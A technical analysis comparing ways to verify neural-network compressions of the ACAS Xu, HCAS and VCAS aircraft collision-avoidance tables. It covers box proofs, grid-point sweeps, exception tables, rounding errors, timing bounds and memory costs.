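Verification tools have become much faster since 2017, when Katz and colleagues needed hours for some of their queries. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) lists times for individual ACAS Xu queries. On eight queries where the claim holds, α,β-CROWN took 1.4 to 1.6 seconds and PyRAT 1.1 to 1.7 seconds. When a claim was false, they found a counterexample in about 0.3 and 0.5 seconds. Other entrants needed up to a minute and a half for the same queries. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), times for similar queries ranged from about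 1.4 seconds to more than a minute, depending on the tool.

However, a second or two per box is a long time when there are millions of boxes. At 1.5 seconds each, the 304,000 boxes of the 2021 slice would take more than five days, longer than the original run, so a fast first pass is still essential. If DeepPoly left a tenth of these boxes open, a modern solver would need about 13 hours for them, compared with the 48 to 63 hours of the 2021 run. These times are rough, because the tenth is an assumption and the competition's queries cover different regions from the boxes. Checking many boxes together on a graphics processor should save much more time.

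Searching for counterexamples first can also reduce the work left for slow solvers. DeepPoly can prove that a box agrees with the table but never that it disagrees, so in 2021 every box it could not prove had to go through those solvers. *Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024) describes a procedure at Airbus that searches for counterexamples, then runs a fast method of the CROWN family, and uses an exact solver only for what is left. The network predicts stresses in an aircraft structure from 216 load values. About 45% of the 1,000 test points were unstable, meaning that a small change in the inputs could push the prediction outside its permitted band. The search found all the unstable points, and few points remained for the exact solver. On the published ACAS Xu networks, such a search could remove many of the 41,000 boxes that DeepPoly could not prove within minutes.

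Lemesle and colleagues also report that Airbus has used PyRAT with the 2021 agreement property on ACAS Xu networks stored as 8-bit integers. The hybrid system uses a network where PyRAT has validated it and the table elsewhere. They don't report how many boxes were proved or how long it took. PyRAT can also round every intermediate result in the pessimistic direction, so that its answers hold for exact arithmetic, which Katz and colleagues could not guarantee for Reluplex. This mode is slower and runs only on ordinary processors. It does not prove that the network on the aircraft computer behaves like the one in the proof.

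### What a proved box guarantees

Damour and colleagues write that they guarantee outputs "exactly the same" as the table's. This is correct in a failed box, because the safety net uses the table itself, and in a proved box with a single advisory, because the network can only output that advisory. Blending the costs of neighbouring grid points would not change the advisory in such a proved box, because if strong left has the lowest cost at all eight corners, it also has the lowest cost in any weighted average of them.

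The property is weaker in the 13% of boxes with several advisories. If a box has strong left at its four left-hand corners and strong right at its four right-hand corners, the network may give either advisory anywhere inside the box. It could change from one to the other close to the left side while the table changes in the middle, or switch back and forth several times. The property allows this just as it allows the network to confuse weak left with strong left in a box that has both at its corners.

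The neighbouring boxes limit the network's error. Each interior grid point belongs to eight three-dimensional boxes, and the network must satisfy the property in every box that has a proof. If the boxes further to the left all have strong left at every corner, the network must give strong left on the side they share with the mixed box, so it can misplace the boundary between the two advisories by less than one grid step.

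One grid step can still be a large distance. If the 39 bearing values in the grid that Boniol and colleagues describe are evenly spaced, they are about 9.5 degrees apart, which is more than 800 ft at a range of 5,000 ft. In a mixed box, the network is guaranteed only to give an advisory that the table gives at one of the surrounding grid points. That is useful, but it does not mean that simulation results for the table also hold for the network.

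### Scores between the corners

For a mixed box, the argument also depends on the table giving only advisories found at the corners when the aircraft's state is inside the box. This is true if the system uses the scores of the nearest grid point, as Julian and colleagues describe. It may not be true if the system interpolates, blending the scores of the surrounding points according to their distance.

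Take two neighbouring corners and three advisories:

| | One corner | Midway | Other corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | **0** | 5 | 10 |
| Strong right | 10 | 5 | **0** |
| Weak left | 4 | **4** | 4 |

From one corner to the other, the cost of strong left rises steadily from 0 to 10, the cost of strong right falls steadily from 10 to 0, and the cost of weak left stays at 4. Weak left therefore has the lowest cost in the middle fifth of the path, even though strong left has the lowest cost at the first corner and strong right at the second.

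This can cause errors in both directions. If the network gives weak left in the middle, as the interpolated table does, the verifier finds a violation and the box goes to the safety net, which uses some memory but does not reduce safety. If the network gives strong left there, it disagrees with the interpolated table but the box still passes, so the claim of identical outputs would be false in a box that has a proof.

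Sources disagree about which lookup the real system uses. MathWorks' *Verify and Deploy Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xu Neural Networks* describes interpolation as necessary and warns that a wrong scheme can lead to collisions. This is vendor documentation and carries less weight than the account of Julian and colleagues, who worked on the tables. But the standard determines which lookup is correct, and an applicant would have to show that the corner rule matches it. If the standard prescribes interpolation, the team could repair the property by adding every advisory that scores best somewhere in the box under the interpolated scores. The design of Christensen and colleagues avoids the question by rounding.

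The problem returns when sensors are uncertain, even with nearest-point lookup, because ACAS Xu then adds up the scores of several state estimates. If two equally likely estimates fall on the two corners above, the table's totals are 10 for strong left, 10 for strong right and 8 for weak left, so weak left wins with the lowest total. A network that gave the same scores, except 6 instead of 4 for weak left, would agree with the table on the best advisory at each corner. But its totals would be 10, 10 and 12, so it would select a strong turn.

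The agreement property cannot rule this out, because it covers only which advisory has the best score, not how large the scores are. The two estimates may even lie in different boxes, each with a single advisory and a complete proof. To cover this case, a verifier would have to bound the error in the scores, which is much harder. The proofs therefore apply to one intruder at a precisely known position.

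### One pair of speeds

The 2021 run also assumes that 438 and 414 ft/s are the worst-case speeds. Damour and colleagues write that this is true "most of the time" because the decisions are similar when an aircraft flies more slowly, but they offer no proof or measurements. Their reason also covers only slower aircraft, while the published networks accept speeds of up to 1,200 ft/s.

A more basic problem is that the argument concerns only the table, and the network may not match the table at every speed. Suppose the table gives strong left in some box at both 438 ft/s and 300 ft/s. A proof that the network gives strong left at 438 ft/s doesn't show that it does so at 300 ft/s, where the input is different and the network may give a different answer. Even if the assumption about the table were entirely correct, the network would still need a check at the other speeds.

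The 2021 run covered one pair of speeds and one time to loss of vertical separation, so the claim of identical outputs for the published design applies only to those values. The encounter described at the beginning, in which both aircraft fly at 120 ft/s with 5 seconds to loss of vertical separation, differs in both speed and time. A system that used the same boxes at other speeds would rely on the network without a proof.

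Pagetti's later runs remove the assumption about speed for the networks they cover, because each five-dimensional box includes a whole interval of each speed. For the adversarial networks, the share of proved boxes hardly changed, from 94% for the slice to 93.4% for all speeds. The slice was therefore a good guide to how many boxes fail, although it could not show which ones fail at other speeds. Judging by the number of boxes, these runs also cover a single time value, so each remaining value needs its own run.

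## Checking every grid point instead of every box

DLR's method checks the networks without a solver. Engineers run each network on every grid point of its table, compare its advisory with the table's, and store each mismatch in a small exception table, which serves as the safety net. In flight, the system first rounds the aircraft's state to the nearest grid point, so the network receives only inputs that the engineers have already checked.

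### Rounding leaves a finite number of inputs

Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, proposed rounding the inputs to ACAS Xu networks before DLR did. They put a rounding step *q* in front of a network *f*, so that the system computes *f*(*q*(*x*)) instead of *f*(*x*). Since *q* has only finitely many possible outputs, a claim about a whole region of encounters can be checked by running the network on every grid point that inputs in the region round to.

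They tested this on property 9 from *Reluplex*, which requires the network to advise a strong left turn. They checked the 60 grid points in the property's region in 2 milliseconds. By their own definition they should have checked 90, because bearings at one edge of the region round to a grid value just outside it. ReluVal, a conventional verifier, needed 0.6 seconds for a small network and 171 seconds for a larger one. Running the two networks on all 860,672 grid points took 0.4 and 0.9 seconds on one processor core.

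Another advantage is that the check runs the network itself instead of a mathematical model of it, so a check run on the flight software includes the floating-point errors that conventional verifiers often ignore.

### DLR's sweep

Jia and Rinard did not say what to do where the network is wrong. In *Towards Certifiable AI in Aviation*, Christensen, Zaeske and colleagues (2024) combined the networks with sparse tables that hold only the points where the networks fail. They also presented a file format for these tables and a viewer that plots the networks' decisions over any two inputs. The format's rules, listed in DLR-KI's *SafetyNet Manifest*, require every allowed input to be covered by at least one network or table, and no two networks or two tables may cover the same input.

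In 2026, Christensen and colleagues applied the method to HCAS and VCAS and released the networks, exception tables and code. The number of stored exceptions follows from the size of the grids and the networks' average agreement with the tables:

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 32 × 41 × 41 = 53,792 | 65 × 39 × 39 × 41 = 4,053,465 |
| Grid points in total | 2,151,680 | 36,481,185 |
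| Average agreement | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Exceptions (calculated) | about 7,500 | about 814,000 |
| Exceptions per network (calculated) | about 190 | about 90,000 |
| Training time | 77 h | 269 h |

The published sizes of the exception tables imply nearly the same counts. Training took about two hours per network for HCAS and 30 hours for VCAS on a workstation with one graphics card.

### Why the two systems differ

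VCAS had lower average agreement than HCAS, although it had far fewer errors than HCAS at the median in DLR's search over network shapes. A few badly trained VCAS networks would explain this. If eight of the nine were perfect, the ninth would have to be wrong at 20% of its points to produce that average. The release contains a separate exception table for each network, so counting the entries would show whether a few networks account for most of the errors.

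Christensen and colleagues propose two causes for the difference in the medians. One is that each VCAS network has 75 times as many training points as an HCAS network. The extra points may help by giving the training more weight updates in each pass, but they are also extra table entries that the network has to reproduce. A final VCAS network has to fit about 97 points per parameter, compared with 2.5 for HCAS.

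The other cause is the jump from 180 to −180 degrees in the two HCAS angles. VCAS has no angles, and its advisories mostly change in one direction as an input rises. The HCAS grid includes both −180 and 180 degrees, so a network has to learn the same answers twice, at opposite ends of its input range. Almost one in ten HCAS grid points has at least one angle at −180 or 180 degrees.

The untried sine and cosine inputs would make −180 and 180 degrees the same input, so the network would give the same scores at both. This would raise the number of inputs from three to five and add only 200 parameters to a network of 21,105. The improvement may be modest, since the scores do not jump anywhere between −180 and 180 degrees, and the current network loses only the ability to apply what it learns near one end to the other. The released exception tables would show whether the errors cluster near the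 ends.

Julian and Kochenderfer, who created HCAS and VCAS, already removed one of the two angles in a different way in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019). They trained HCAS networks on the intruder's forward and sideways distance instead of its range and bearing, but to get tighter bounds in their proofs, not to reduce errors.

### A rounding error in an encounter

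Together, the sweep and the exception table guarantee that the controller gives the original table's advisory at every grid point. This guarantee doesn't cover the states between grid points, where real encounters almost always lie. The HCAS grid, for example, has a bearing only every 9 degrees.

Suppose that an intruder is 5,000 ft away, 4.4 degrees to the right of the ownship's nose and flying the opposite way. Both aircraft fly at 200 ft/s and there is no vertical separation. The system rounds the bearing to 0 and treats the intruder as dead ahead. In an exact head-on encounter, left and right turns score equally by symmetry, so the table has to break the tie somehow. Assume that it gives strong right. With idealised turns at 3 degrees a second, the smallest distances between the aircraft would be:

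| Ownship's manoeuvre | Smallest distance |
|---|---|
| Straight on | 384 ft |
| Strong right | 436 ft |
| Strong left | about 1,160 ft |

Strong right therefore fails to keep the aircraft 500 ft apart, the limit for a near mid-air collision. If the intruder were 4.6 degrees to the right, the system would round the bearing to 9 degrees, where the table should clearly favour strong left. A shift of 0.2 degrees, or about 17 ft at this distance, reverses the turn. Recalculating a second later does not help, because by then the ownship has turned 3 degrees to the right, the intruder is 1.7 degrees to the right of its nose, and the bearing still rounds to 0.

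Interpolating between the table's grid points would give a left turn here. The scores at 9 degrees would get 49% of the weight and those at 0 degrees 51%. Left and right are tied at 0 degrees, so the better score for left at 9 degrees would decide the turn.

Range has 25 ft steps only below 100 ft, where a near collision has already happened. From 5,000 to 21,000 ft the steps are 2,000 ft, so rounding can move the intruder by up to 1,000 ft. VCAS has 25 ft altitude steps when the two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, where they matter more. It treats an intruder 12 ft above the ownship as level with it and one 13 ft above as 25 ft higher, so the advisory could also switch between climbing and descending.

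### Does the original table round or interpolate?

Christensen and colleagues say that the original tables interpolate between grid points and that rounding deliberately departs from this. However, Julian and colleagues, whom they cite for this, describe nearest-point lookup, as do Julian and Kochenderfer for the VCAS table. If the original tables do use nearest-point lookup, rounding reproduces it, and the hybrid controller also matches the table between grid points. The bad turn in the example would then be a fault in the table that the controller copies. *Using Deep RL to Improve the ACAS-Xu Policy* lists having to match continuous observations to a grid among the drawbacks of ACAS Xu itself.

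Rounding the time to loss of vertical separation adds an error. The HCAS table that Julian and Kochenderfer describe has about 21.8 million points and 81 time values, one for each second from 0 to 80. The DLR networks cover eight of these values, so the sweep checks only about a tenth of that table. The table has an entry for 52 seconds, but rounding to the nearest of the eight values gives 60. Julian and Kochenderfer round down to 40 instead, which treats the encounter as more urgent than it is.

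### Points and boxes compared

| | Box proofs of 2021 | Grid-point sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs checked | Every point in a proved box | Grid points |
| Advisory guaranteed | One that the table gives at a corner of the box | The table's own advisory |
| Between grid points | Covered by the proof | Covered only by rounding |
| Checking time | 48 to 63 hours for 304,000 boxes | About a second per million points |
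| Public code and networks | No | Yes |

The sweep doesn't verify a network that runs without the rounding step. Such a network could be right at 0 and 9 degrees but turn the wrong way at 4 degrees, and the sweep would miss the error. A box proof would rule this out. In boxes with several advisories, however, the sweep is stricter because it requires a specific advisory at every corner.

The sweep takes much less computing time than checking every box. At the speed Jia and Rinard measured for their larger network, checking all 36 million VCAS points would take about 40 seconds. A computer a hundred times slower would take about an hour, so engineers could repeat the sweep on the flight computer. They would need to, because Christensen and colleagues trained and timed their system on a workstation, and another processor's arithmetic could change the network's choice where two scores are almost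 equal. That would create an exception that the table does not contain.

Solvers can also handle very large numbers of regions if each is easy. Julian and Kochenderfer ran 14.8 billion ReluVal queries on HCAS networks in 227 processor-hours, or about 55 microseconds per query. Their networks had only five layers of 25 neurons, and they cut the space into 74 million small cells. Much of the computing time in 2021 therefore probably came from larger networks, larger boxes and older solvers.

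If a network's advisory at a corner of a box is not among the table's advisories for that box, the box fails and needs no solver. A sweep of the grid points would find all such boxes within seconds, so the solver would only have to check the rest.

Anyone can repeat DLR's sweep with the released files and count the exceptions. The 2021 proofs cannot be repeated because, as Christensen and colleagues point out, their implementation details are not public. This matters because the number of failed boxes in 2021 is still unclear.

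### How far HCAS and VCAS are from the standards

HCAS and VCAS are much simpler than the systems in DO-386 and DO-385, the standard for ACAS Xa. Christensen and colleagues list the main differences:

| | HCAS and VCAS | Standards |
|---|---|---|
| Range to intruder | Up to 56,000 ft | Up to about 85,000 ft |
| Speed of each aircraft (horizontal system) | 200 ft/s | 0 to 1,013 ft/s |
| Closing speed | Up to 400 ft/s | Up to about 2,025 ft/s |
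| Horizontal advisories | Five | Turns towards a target track angle, with reversals |
| Vertical rate | Up to 6,000 ft/min | Up to 10,000 ft/min |
| Vertical advisories | Nine | About 14 |
| Grid points per horizontal network | 53,792 | About 1.2 billion |
| Grid points per vertical network | 4.05 million | About 130 million |

The fixed speeds are the largest simplification. At 400 ft/s, an intruder 5,000 ft ahead arrives in 12.5 seconds, but at 2,025 ft/s it arrives in 2.5 seconds. The fixed speeds also affect the evidence that the table itself is safe, which the sweep does not test. Julian and Kochenderfer calculated every position the aircraft could reach under their HCAS networks, with the ownship at 200 ft/s and the intruder at 185 ft/s, and proved that an intruder on a straight path never comes closer than 1,046 ft. They could not prove safety when both speeds were equal, as they are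 in DLR's version, partly because their method overestimates how far each aircraft can move.

Checking 1.2 billion points would take only about 20 minutes per network on one processor core, but training would be the bottleneck. If training time grew in proportion to the number of points, each network would take about a year to train on DLR's workstation, compared with 30 hours for a VCAS network.

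The estimate of 1.2 billion points is probably too high for a system that copies the existing tables. It assumes steps as fine as those in the open-source tables, or roughly 140 values for each of the two speeds. The operational tables that Boniol and colleagues describe have 12 values for each speed and about 9 million points for each combination of previous advisory and time. On that grid, each network would need about 66 hours of training and ten seconds of checking. All 50 networks would take about four and a half months on one workstation, or a few days on a cluster.

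The number of exceptions is harder to predict. The operational tables have 450 million points. Networks as accurate as those for HCAS would leave 1.6 million exceptions, while networks that match the table at 95.4% of points, as the regular network from 2021 did, would leave about 21 million.

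## The switch that runs in flight and the memory it needs

In flight, the check module must determine whether the current state is one of the failures engineers found after training the networks, and it must do so in a predictable time on a small computer. The record of these failures also takes up memory. Because the networks are used to save memory, a hybrid controller is worth building only if the record takes up less memory than the networks save.

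### From the aircraft's state to an advisory

Christensen and colleagues consult the exception table before the network. In their HCAS controller, one cycle comes down to five steps:

1. Check that every input lies within its permitted range.
2. Round every input to the nearest grid value.
3. Use the previous advisory and the time value to select one of the 40 networks and its exception table.
4. Search that table for the rounded state.
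5. If the state is there, issue the stored advisory. Otherwise, run the network on the rounded state and issue the best-scored advisory.

The 2021 design has no rounding step. Its check module looks for the exact state among the failed boxes.

The order of steps 4 and 5 doesn't change the advisory. The controller could run the network first and let a stored entry override its output. Searching first saves time only when the state is an exception. Engineers of real-time systems have to plan for the slowest case, which here is a search that finds nothing followed by a full run of the network.

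### Finding an exception

Christensen and colleagues store the exceptions in a k-d tree, a search structure that splits points by one coordinate at a time. Suppose there are five exceptions, each with a range and a bearing: (500 ft, 0°), (1,000 ft, −9°), (2,000 ft, 9°), (3,000 ft, −18°) and (5,000 ft, 0°). The middle point by range, at 2,000 ft, goes at the top of the tree. The two closer points go into the left branch and the two more distant ones into the right, and the tree then splits each branch by bearing.

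To look up (5,000 ft, 0°), the program goes right at the top because 5,000 is more than 2,000, and finds the point there. To look up (5,000 ft, −9°), it goes right, then left because −9 is less than 0, and reaches (3,000 ft, −18°). That point doesn't match and has nothing below it, so the program uses the network's output.

Each level roughly halves the number of points left to search. Searching the roughly 190 exceptions of an average HCAS network takes about 8 levels, and searching the 90,000 of an average VCAS network takes about 17.

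Programmers mostly use k-d trees to find the nearest stored point, and this search returns a point even when none matches exactly. In the example, the nearest exception to (5,000 ft, −9°) may well be (5,000 ft, 0°), whose advisory could be a turn in the wrong direction. The check module must therefore accept only an exact match. However, the HCAS angles are multiples of π/20, which a computer can store only approximately. If the rounding step and the exception table calculate the same angle differently, the last digit may differ. The search then misses the exception, and the network issues the advisory that the sweep found to be wrong. Numbering the grid values and comparing whole numbers prevents this. Christensen and colleagues mention such grid indices as a way to save memory, but the gain in reliability seems at least as important.

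Damour and colleagues store the lower and upper corners of each box where the proof failed. A simple program could go through this list and check whether each coordinate of the state lies between the two corners. Because the boxes are cells of a regular grid, a program can instead calculate which cell contains the state and look up one bit that records whether the proof failed there. The bits for the 304,000 boxes of the 2021 run occupy 38 kB, and the lookup always takes the same time.

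### Inputs outside the checked range

A list of failures has an unsafe default, because the controller sends any state not on the list to the network, including states that nobody has checked. At speeds outside the 2021 slice, for example, the check module would find no failed box and pass the state to the network. The controller therefore needs a separate test of whether the input lies in the checked region.

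DLR's rounding step hides the problem further, because it turns every number into some grid value. HCAS has a single speed of 200 ft/s for both aircraft. Rounding would silently change an intruder's speed from 1,000 ft/s to 200 ft/s, and the controller would return an advisory that is correct for a much slower encounter. The range check therefore has to come before the rounding. Christensen and colleagues write that comparing inputs with the permitted ranges reliably detects those outside them, and they leave the response to the surrounding system.

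The right response depends on the input. Suppose an intruder is just beyond 56,000 ft, the largest range in HCAS. At the closing speed of 400 ft/s that HCAS assumes, it is at least 140 seconds away, so clear of conflict is a reasonable answer, but at the 2,025 ft/s that the standards allow, it is 28 seconds away.

### The time one cycle takes

Christensen and colleagues timed their complete controllers on the workstation used to train them. On the processor alone, HCAS took 20 microseconds per input on average and VCAS took 46. On the graphics card they took 33 and 57 microseconds, because the networks are so small that moving data to and from the card takes more time than the card saves. Even the slowest of these averages is less than a ten-thousandth of the one-second cycle.

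That margin is smaller than it looks. An aircraft computer is much slower than a workstation, and ACAS Xu may have to evaluate several state estimates for each of up to 30 intruders. Boniol and colleagues measured one network run on four embedded boards, using the 45 published networks without any check module, and compared it with their decision diagrams:

| Board | Network, average | Network, longest | Decision diagram, average | Decision diagram, longest |
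|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeagleBone Green | 514 µs | 16.4 ms | 7.4 µs | 5.8 ms |
| BeagleBone X15 | 72 µs | 5.3 ms | 2.9 µs | 1.1 ms |
| RISC-V board | 279 µs | 4.6 ms | 5.4 µs | 0.4 ms |
| Kria KR260 | 199 µs | 1.4 ms | 3.1 µs | 0.2 ms |

At 514 microseconds a run, processing 30 intruders with ten state estimates each would take about 0.15 seconds. These averages may be too low, because some of the timed calls probably did not run a whole network. The shortest network time on the Kria board was 0.09 microseconds, which is too short for a processor of this kind to do 13,000 multiplications. The longest times probably include interruptions by the operating system.

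Certification needs an upper bound on the running time, which no number of measurements can provide. Pagetti lists the ability to calculate a tight bound among the requirements of DO-178C, the standard for airborne software. She presents ACETONE, which turns a trained network into plain C code. The code for one decreasing128 network took 534,000 processor cycles on an ARM Cortex-A15. The analysis tool OTAWA calculated a bound of 6.1 million cycles for a simpler ARM chip, so the two numbers are not directly comparable.

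The bound depends heavily on how the code is structured. For the same network, code from another generator, Keras2c, took twice as many cycles when measured, but its bound was 36.8 million cycles. The code calls each layer through a pointer, and the analysis tool can't determine which layer a call will reach, so it computes the bound as if every call reached the layer that takes the most cycles.

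A 100 MHz processor has 100 million cycles a second, enough for 16 network runs at the bound of 6.1 million cycles each. That is easily enough for one intruder but not for 30. Engineers building a hybrid controller would also have to bound the time spent searching the exception table. The depth of the tree bounds a search for an exact match, but a nearest-point search may have to visit several branches.

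### One file that describes the controller

DLR's controllers come with a manifest, a JSON file that describes all their parts. It specifies the number format (32-bit floating point), the number of outputs, and the unit and grid of each input. Each grid consists of sections with a minimum, a maximum and a step. For example, the HCAS range grid begins with a section from 0 to 100 ft in steps of 25 ft. The manifest also lists the network files and exception tables, each with the conditions under which it applies. For example, one HCAS network and one exception table both apply when the previous advisory is clear of conflict and the time is 0.

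A program can derive the permitted ranges, the grid values for rounding and the choice of network from this file, which covers the first three steps of the cycle. An auditor can also see in it which inputs the controller is specified to handle. DLR-KI adds rules for a valid set of files. One requires the same number format throughout, which reduces but does not remove the risk of mismatched angles. Another requires each exception table to determine whether it covers a given input or the controller has to query the network. The exception table is therefore also the check module in DLR's design.

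A standard JSON checker can only test the form of one file at a time. Rules that compare several files, such as the rule that every input has an answer, need a separate validator. None of the listed rules requires a checksum, so if someone retrains a network and forgets to rebuild its exception table, the files may still pass every rule as long as their version numbers are compatible. The controller would then rely on exceptions built for a different network. Storing a checksum of the weights in the exception table would expose the mistake.

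### Proofs over real numbers, networks in rounded arithmetic

A proof over real numbers may not hold on an aircraft computer, which rounds after almost every operation. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) shows how this can happen, using a simple robot as an example.

The robot drives towards a wall and can only move forwards or stand still. Once per control cycle it may choose any speed that doesn't take it past the wall before the next cycle. This rule is safe over real numbers. If the wall is 1 m away and a cycle lasts a second, the robot may choose exactly 1 m/s and stop at the wall. If it actually moves a thousandth faster, it hits the wall. Braking earlier only postpones the problem, because the robot can never back away and further errors keep moving it forwards. If it may also reverse, a rule with a small safety margin works.

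Teuber and colleagues build this margin into the proof. They add an error of limited size to the system, prove that the system stays safe for any error within that limit, and then use a tool called Daisy to generate an implementation whose rounding errors stay below the limit. They applied this to two versions of adaptive cruise control and to VCAS. One of the cruise control rules did not tolerate errors in its output, so they changed it. For VCAS, they report limited robustness.

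The box proofs of 2021 face the same problem. They show that the winning advisory has a lower score than the others everywhere in a box, but the margin may be arbitrarily small. If rounding can change each score by up to ε, the proof holds on the aircraft only where the margin is greater than 2ε. As a rough guide to ε, Pagetti reports that ACETONE's code reproduces the training software's outputs to within about a millionth, although the training software also rounds. Engineers could have the verifier prove a margin of, say, a hundred-thousandth instead of zero. The additional boxes that fail this stricter test would go to the safety net, and there should be few of them.

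In low-precision arithmetic with eight binary digits after the point, truncation causes an error of up to 0.004 in each number. A neuron that adds up 50 such products can be off by 0.2, while at close range the scaled costs of two advisories may differ by only 0.013. An 8-bit network therefore needs its own proof, of the kind Airbus has obtained with PyRAT.

In DLR's method, sweeping the grid points on the flight computer already covers rounding errors. Christensen and colleagues suggest shrinking the networks further by pruning (removing weights that matter little) and by using fewer bits per number. These steps change the advisories at some grid points, so the sweep has to come after both.

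### The memory figures of 2021

Damour and colleagues give inconsistent figures for the memory their design needs. The sizes of the failed boxes quoted earlier (974, 4.1 and 4.0 kB) come from the text of their paper. Its tables give different sizes, which Christensen and colleagues cite, and also count the failed boxes:

| Networks | Failed boxes | Box bounds | Parameters in 45 networks | Network size in the paper | Size at 4 bytes per parameter (calculated) |
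|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 24,057 | 564 kB | 598,725 | 102.6 MB | 2.28 MiB |
| regular50 | 6,912 | 162 kB | 713,475 | 122.4 MB | 2.72 MiB |
| decreasing128 | 1,664 | 39 kB | 1,270,305 | 217.8 MB | 4.85 MiB |

At 24 bytes per box, the counts match the sizes in the tables exactly (in units of 1,024 bytes). The three figures in the text, which imply about 41,000, 170 and 170 boxes, are therefore probably left over from an earlier version. The proofs failed in 7.9%, 2.3% and 0.5% of the 304,000 boxes, though these shares depend on the solver and its time limit. In 2023, Pagetti reported about 49,000 unproved boxes for the published networks, twice as many as in 2021.

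The paper's network sizes are too large by a factor of 45. The 713,475 parameters of regular50 already include all 45 networks and take up 2.72 MiB (a MiB is 1,048,576 bytes). Multiplying by 45 again gives the paper's 122.4 MB, and the other two rows contain the same error. Clavière et al. and Pagetti both put the 45 networks at about 3 MB, which fits the corrected sizes.

The paper's parameter counts don't match the layer widths it describes. Those widths give 13,305 parameters per network for regular50 and 11,717 for decreasing128, or about 2 MB for 45 networks of either kind, but the paper's tables list 15,855 and 28,229. In each case, the difference is exactly the number of parameters in one more hidden layer as wide as the first, so the paper either leaves a layer out of its description or counts one too many in its tables.

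Christensen and colleagues accept the sizes of 122 and 218 MB and conclude that large networks take up most of the memory in the 2021 design, while the exception table takes up most of it in theirs. With the corrected sizes, the networks and box bounds together take about 2.8 MiB for the published networks, 2.9 MiB for regular50 and 4.9 MiB for decreasing128. The networks still account for most of that memory, but they cover every speed and nine time values, while the box bounds cover only one pair of speeds and one time value.

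The 24 bytes hold only the corners of a box, with three coordinates each. The safety net also needs the table's answers. Storing an advisory for each of the eight corners would add 8 bytes per box, and storing all five scores at 16 bits each would instead add 80 bytes. Neighbouring failed boxes share corners, so the actual increase would be smaller.

When boxes cover all speeds, each has five dimensions, and storing its two corners takes 40 bytes. Pagetti's best networks left 2.4 and 2.6 million boxes unproved, so storing the bounds would take about 100 MB per network for one time value and 900 MB for nine. Boniol and colleagues cite a figure of the same order from another publication, at least 65 MB for networks with a safety net when one input is fixed. Using one bit to mark every box as proved or unproved would take 4.6 MB per time value, or 41 MB for nine, not counting the table's answers.

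### DLR's figures against a plain array

Christensen and colleagues measured 4.76 MiB for HCAS and 222.83 MiB for VCAS. They compare these with the 4 GiB that ACAS Xu needs, a reduction by a factor of about 860 for HCAS and 18 for VCAS. But HCAS and VCAS are much smaller systems than ACAS Xu. At four bytes per score, the HCAS table takes 41 MiB and the VCAS table 1,250 MiB, so the reductions relative to their own tables are by factors of about 9 and 6.

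DLR's networks learn only the winning advisory, and the controller rounds every input to a grid point. A plain array with one advisory per grid point, read after the same rounding, therefore returns the same advisory for every possible state. It needs no training, sweep or check module. It takes one byte per grid point, or less if several advisories share a byte. Three bits are enough for the five HCAS advisories and four for the nine VCAS ones.

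| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Exception tables | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Hybrid controller in total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Array at one byte per point (calculated) | 2.05 MiB | 34.8 MiB |
| Array with packed bits (calculated) | 0.77 MiB | 17.4 MiB |

The published hybrid controllers are 2.3 times as large as the plain array for HCAS and 6.4 times as large for VCAS. For HCAS, the networks alone are larger than the array, so they wouldn't save memory even if they made no errors.

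Most of the memory in VCAS is overhead. The k-d tree, from Python's SciPy library, takes about 280 bytes for each exception (210 for HCAS). It is a third the size of an ordinary Python dictionary, which took 677 MiB. Christensen and colleagues point out that an exception needs only four bytes for each coordinate and one for the advisory, or 17 bytes for VCAS and 13 for HCAS. They estimate that the VCAS controller would then shrink to about 20 MiB. Their own counts imply roughly 15 MiB, so the estimate may include space for a search structure.

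At 15 to 20 MiB, the VCAS controller is smaller than an array with one byte per point and about the same size as a packed array. Identifying each exception by its grid index would shrink the controller further. A VCAS network has about 4 million grid points, so an exception needs 22 bits for the index and four for the advisory, which fit in four bytes. The controller would then take about 4.5 MiB, a quarter of the packed array's size. HCAS would still need at least 3.2 MiB for its networks, and storing each weight in one byte would only shrink them to the size of the packed array.

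### When the hybrid is smaller

Four numbers determine the comparison. Let *N* be the number of grid points, *W* the size of the networks in bytes, *e* the share of points at which they are wrong, and *b* the bytes per exception. The hybrid controller takes *W* + *e* × *N* × *b* bytes. An array with *d* bytes per point takes *d* × *N*. Dividing both by *N* shows that the hybrid is smaller if

*W*/*N* + *e* × *b* < *d*.

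For an array at one byte per point, *d* is 1. The DLR controllers then compare as follows, in bytes per grid point:

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks (*W*/*N*) | 1.57 | 0.04 |
| Exceptions in the k-d tree (*e* × *b*) | 0.7 | 6.2 |
| Exceptions at 13 or 17 bytes (*e* × *b*) | 0.05 | 0.4 |

HCAS fails because it has too few grid points for 40 networks of this size. In VCAS, each network serves 75 times as many points, so its size hardly matters and the result depends on how many exceptions there are and how much memory each one takes. The VCAS networks are wrong at 2.23% of points. To use less memory than the array, they would have to be wrong at fewer than 0.34% with the k-d tree, but only fewer than 5.6% at 17 bytes per exception.

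The rule also applies to the 2021 run. Its slice of the ACAS Xu table has about 312,000 grid points, so an array of advisories would take 312 kB. The five regular50 networks for this slice take 317 kB, and the bounds of the failed boxes add 166 kB. The array would be smaller, but it returns the advisory of the nearest grid point, whereas the networks can change advisory anywhere inside a mixed box.

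### At the size of the real tables

The operational tables that Boniol and colleagues describe have about 449 million grid points. At this scale the networks take up a negligible share of the memory, so the comparison depends on how often they are wrong and how compactly the controller stores exceptions. Each exception takes 21 bytes as five coordinates plus the advisory, or four bytes as a grid index. The sizes below assume 50 networks of 53 KB each. The two agreement rates come from the 2021 regular network and DLR's HCAS networks.

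| Representation | Memory (calculated, except for the first and last rows) |
|---|---|
| Original tables with all scores | 4.7 GB |
| Array of advisories, one byte per point | 449 MB |
| Array of advisories, three bits per point | 168 MB |
| Hybrid, 95.4% agreement, 21 bytes per exception | 436 MB |
| Hybrid, 95.4% agreement, 4 bytes per exception | 85 MB |
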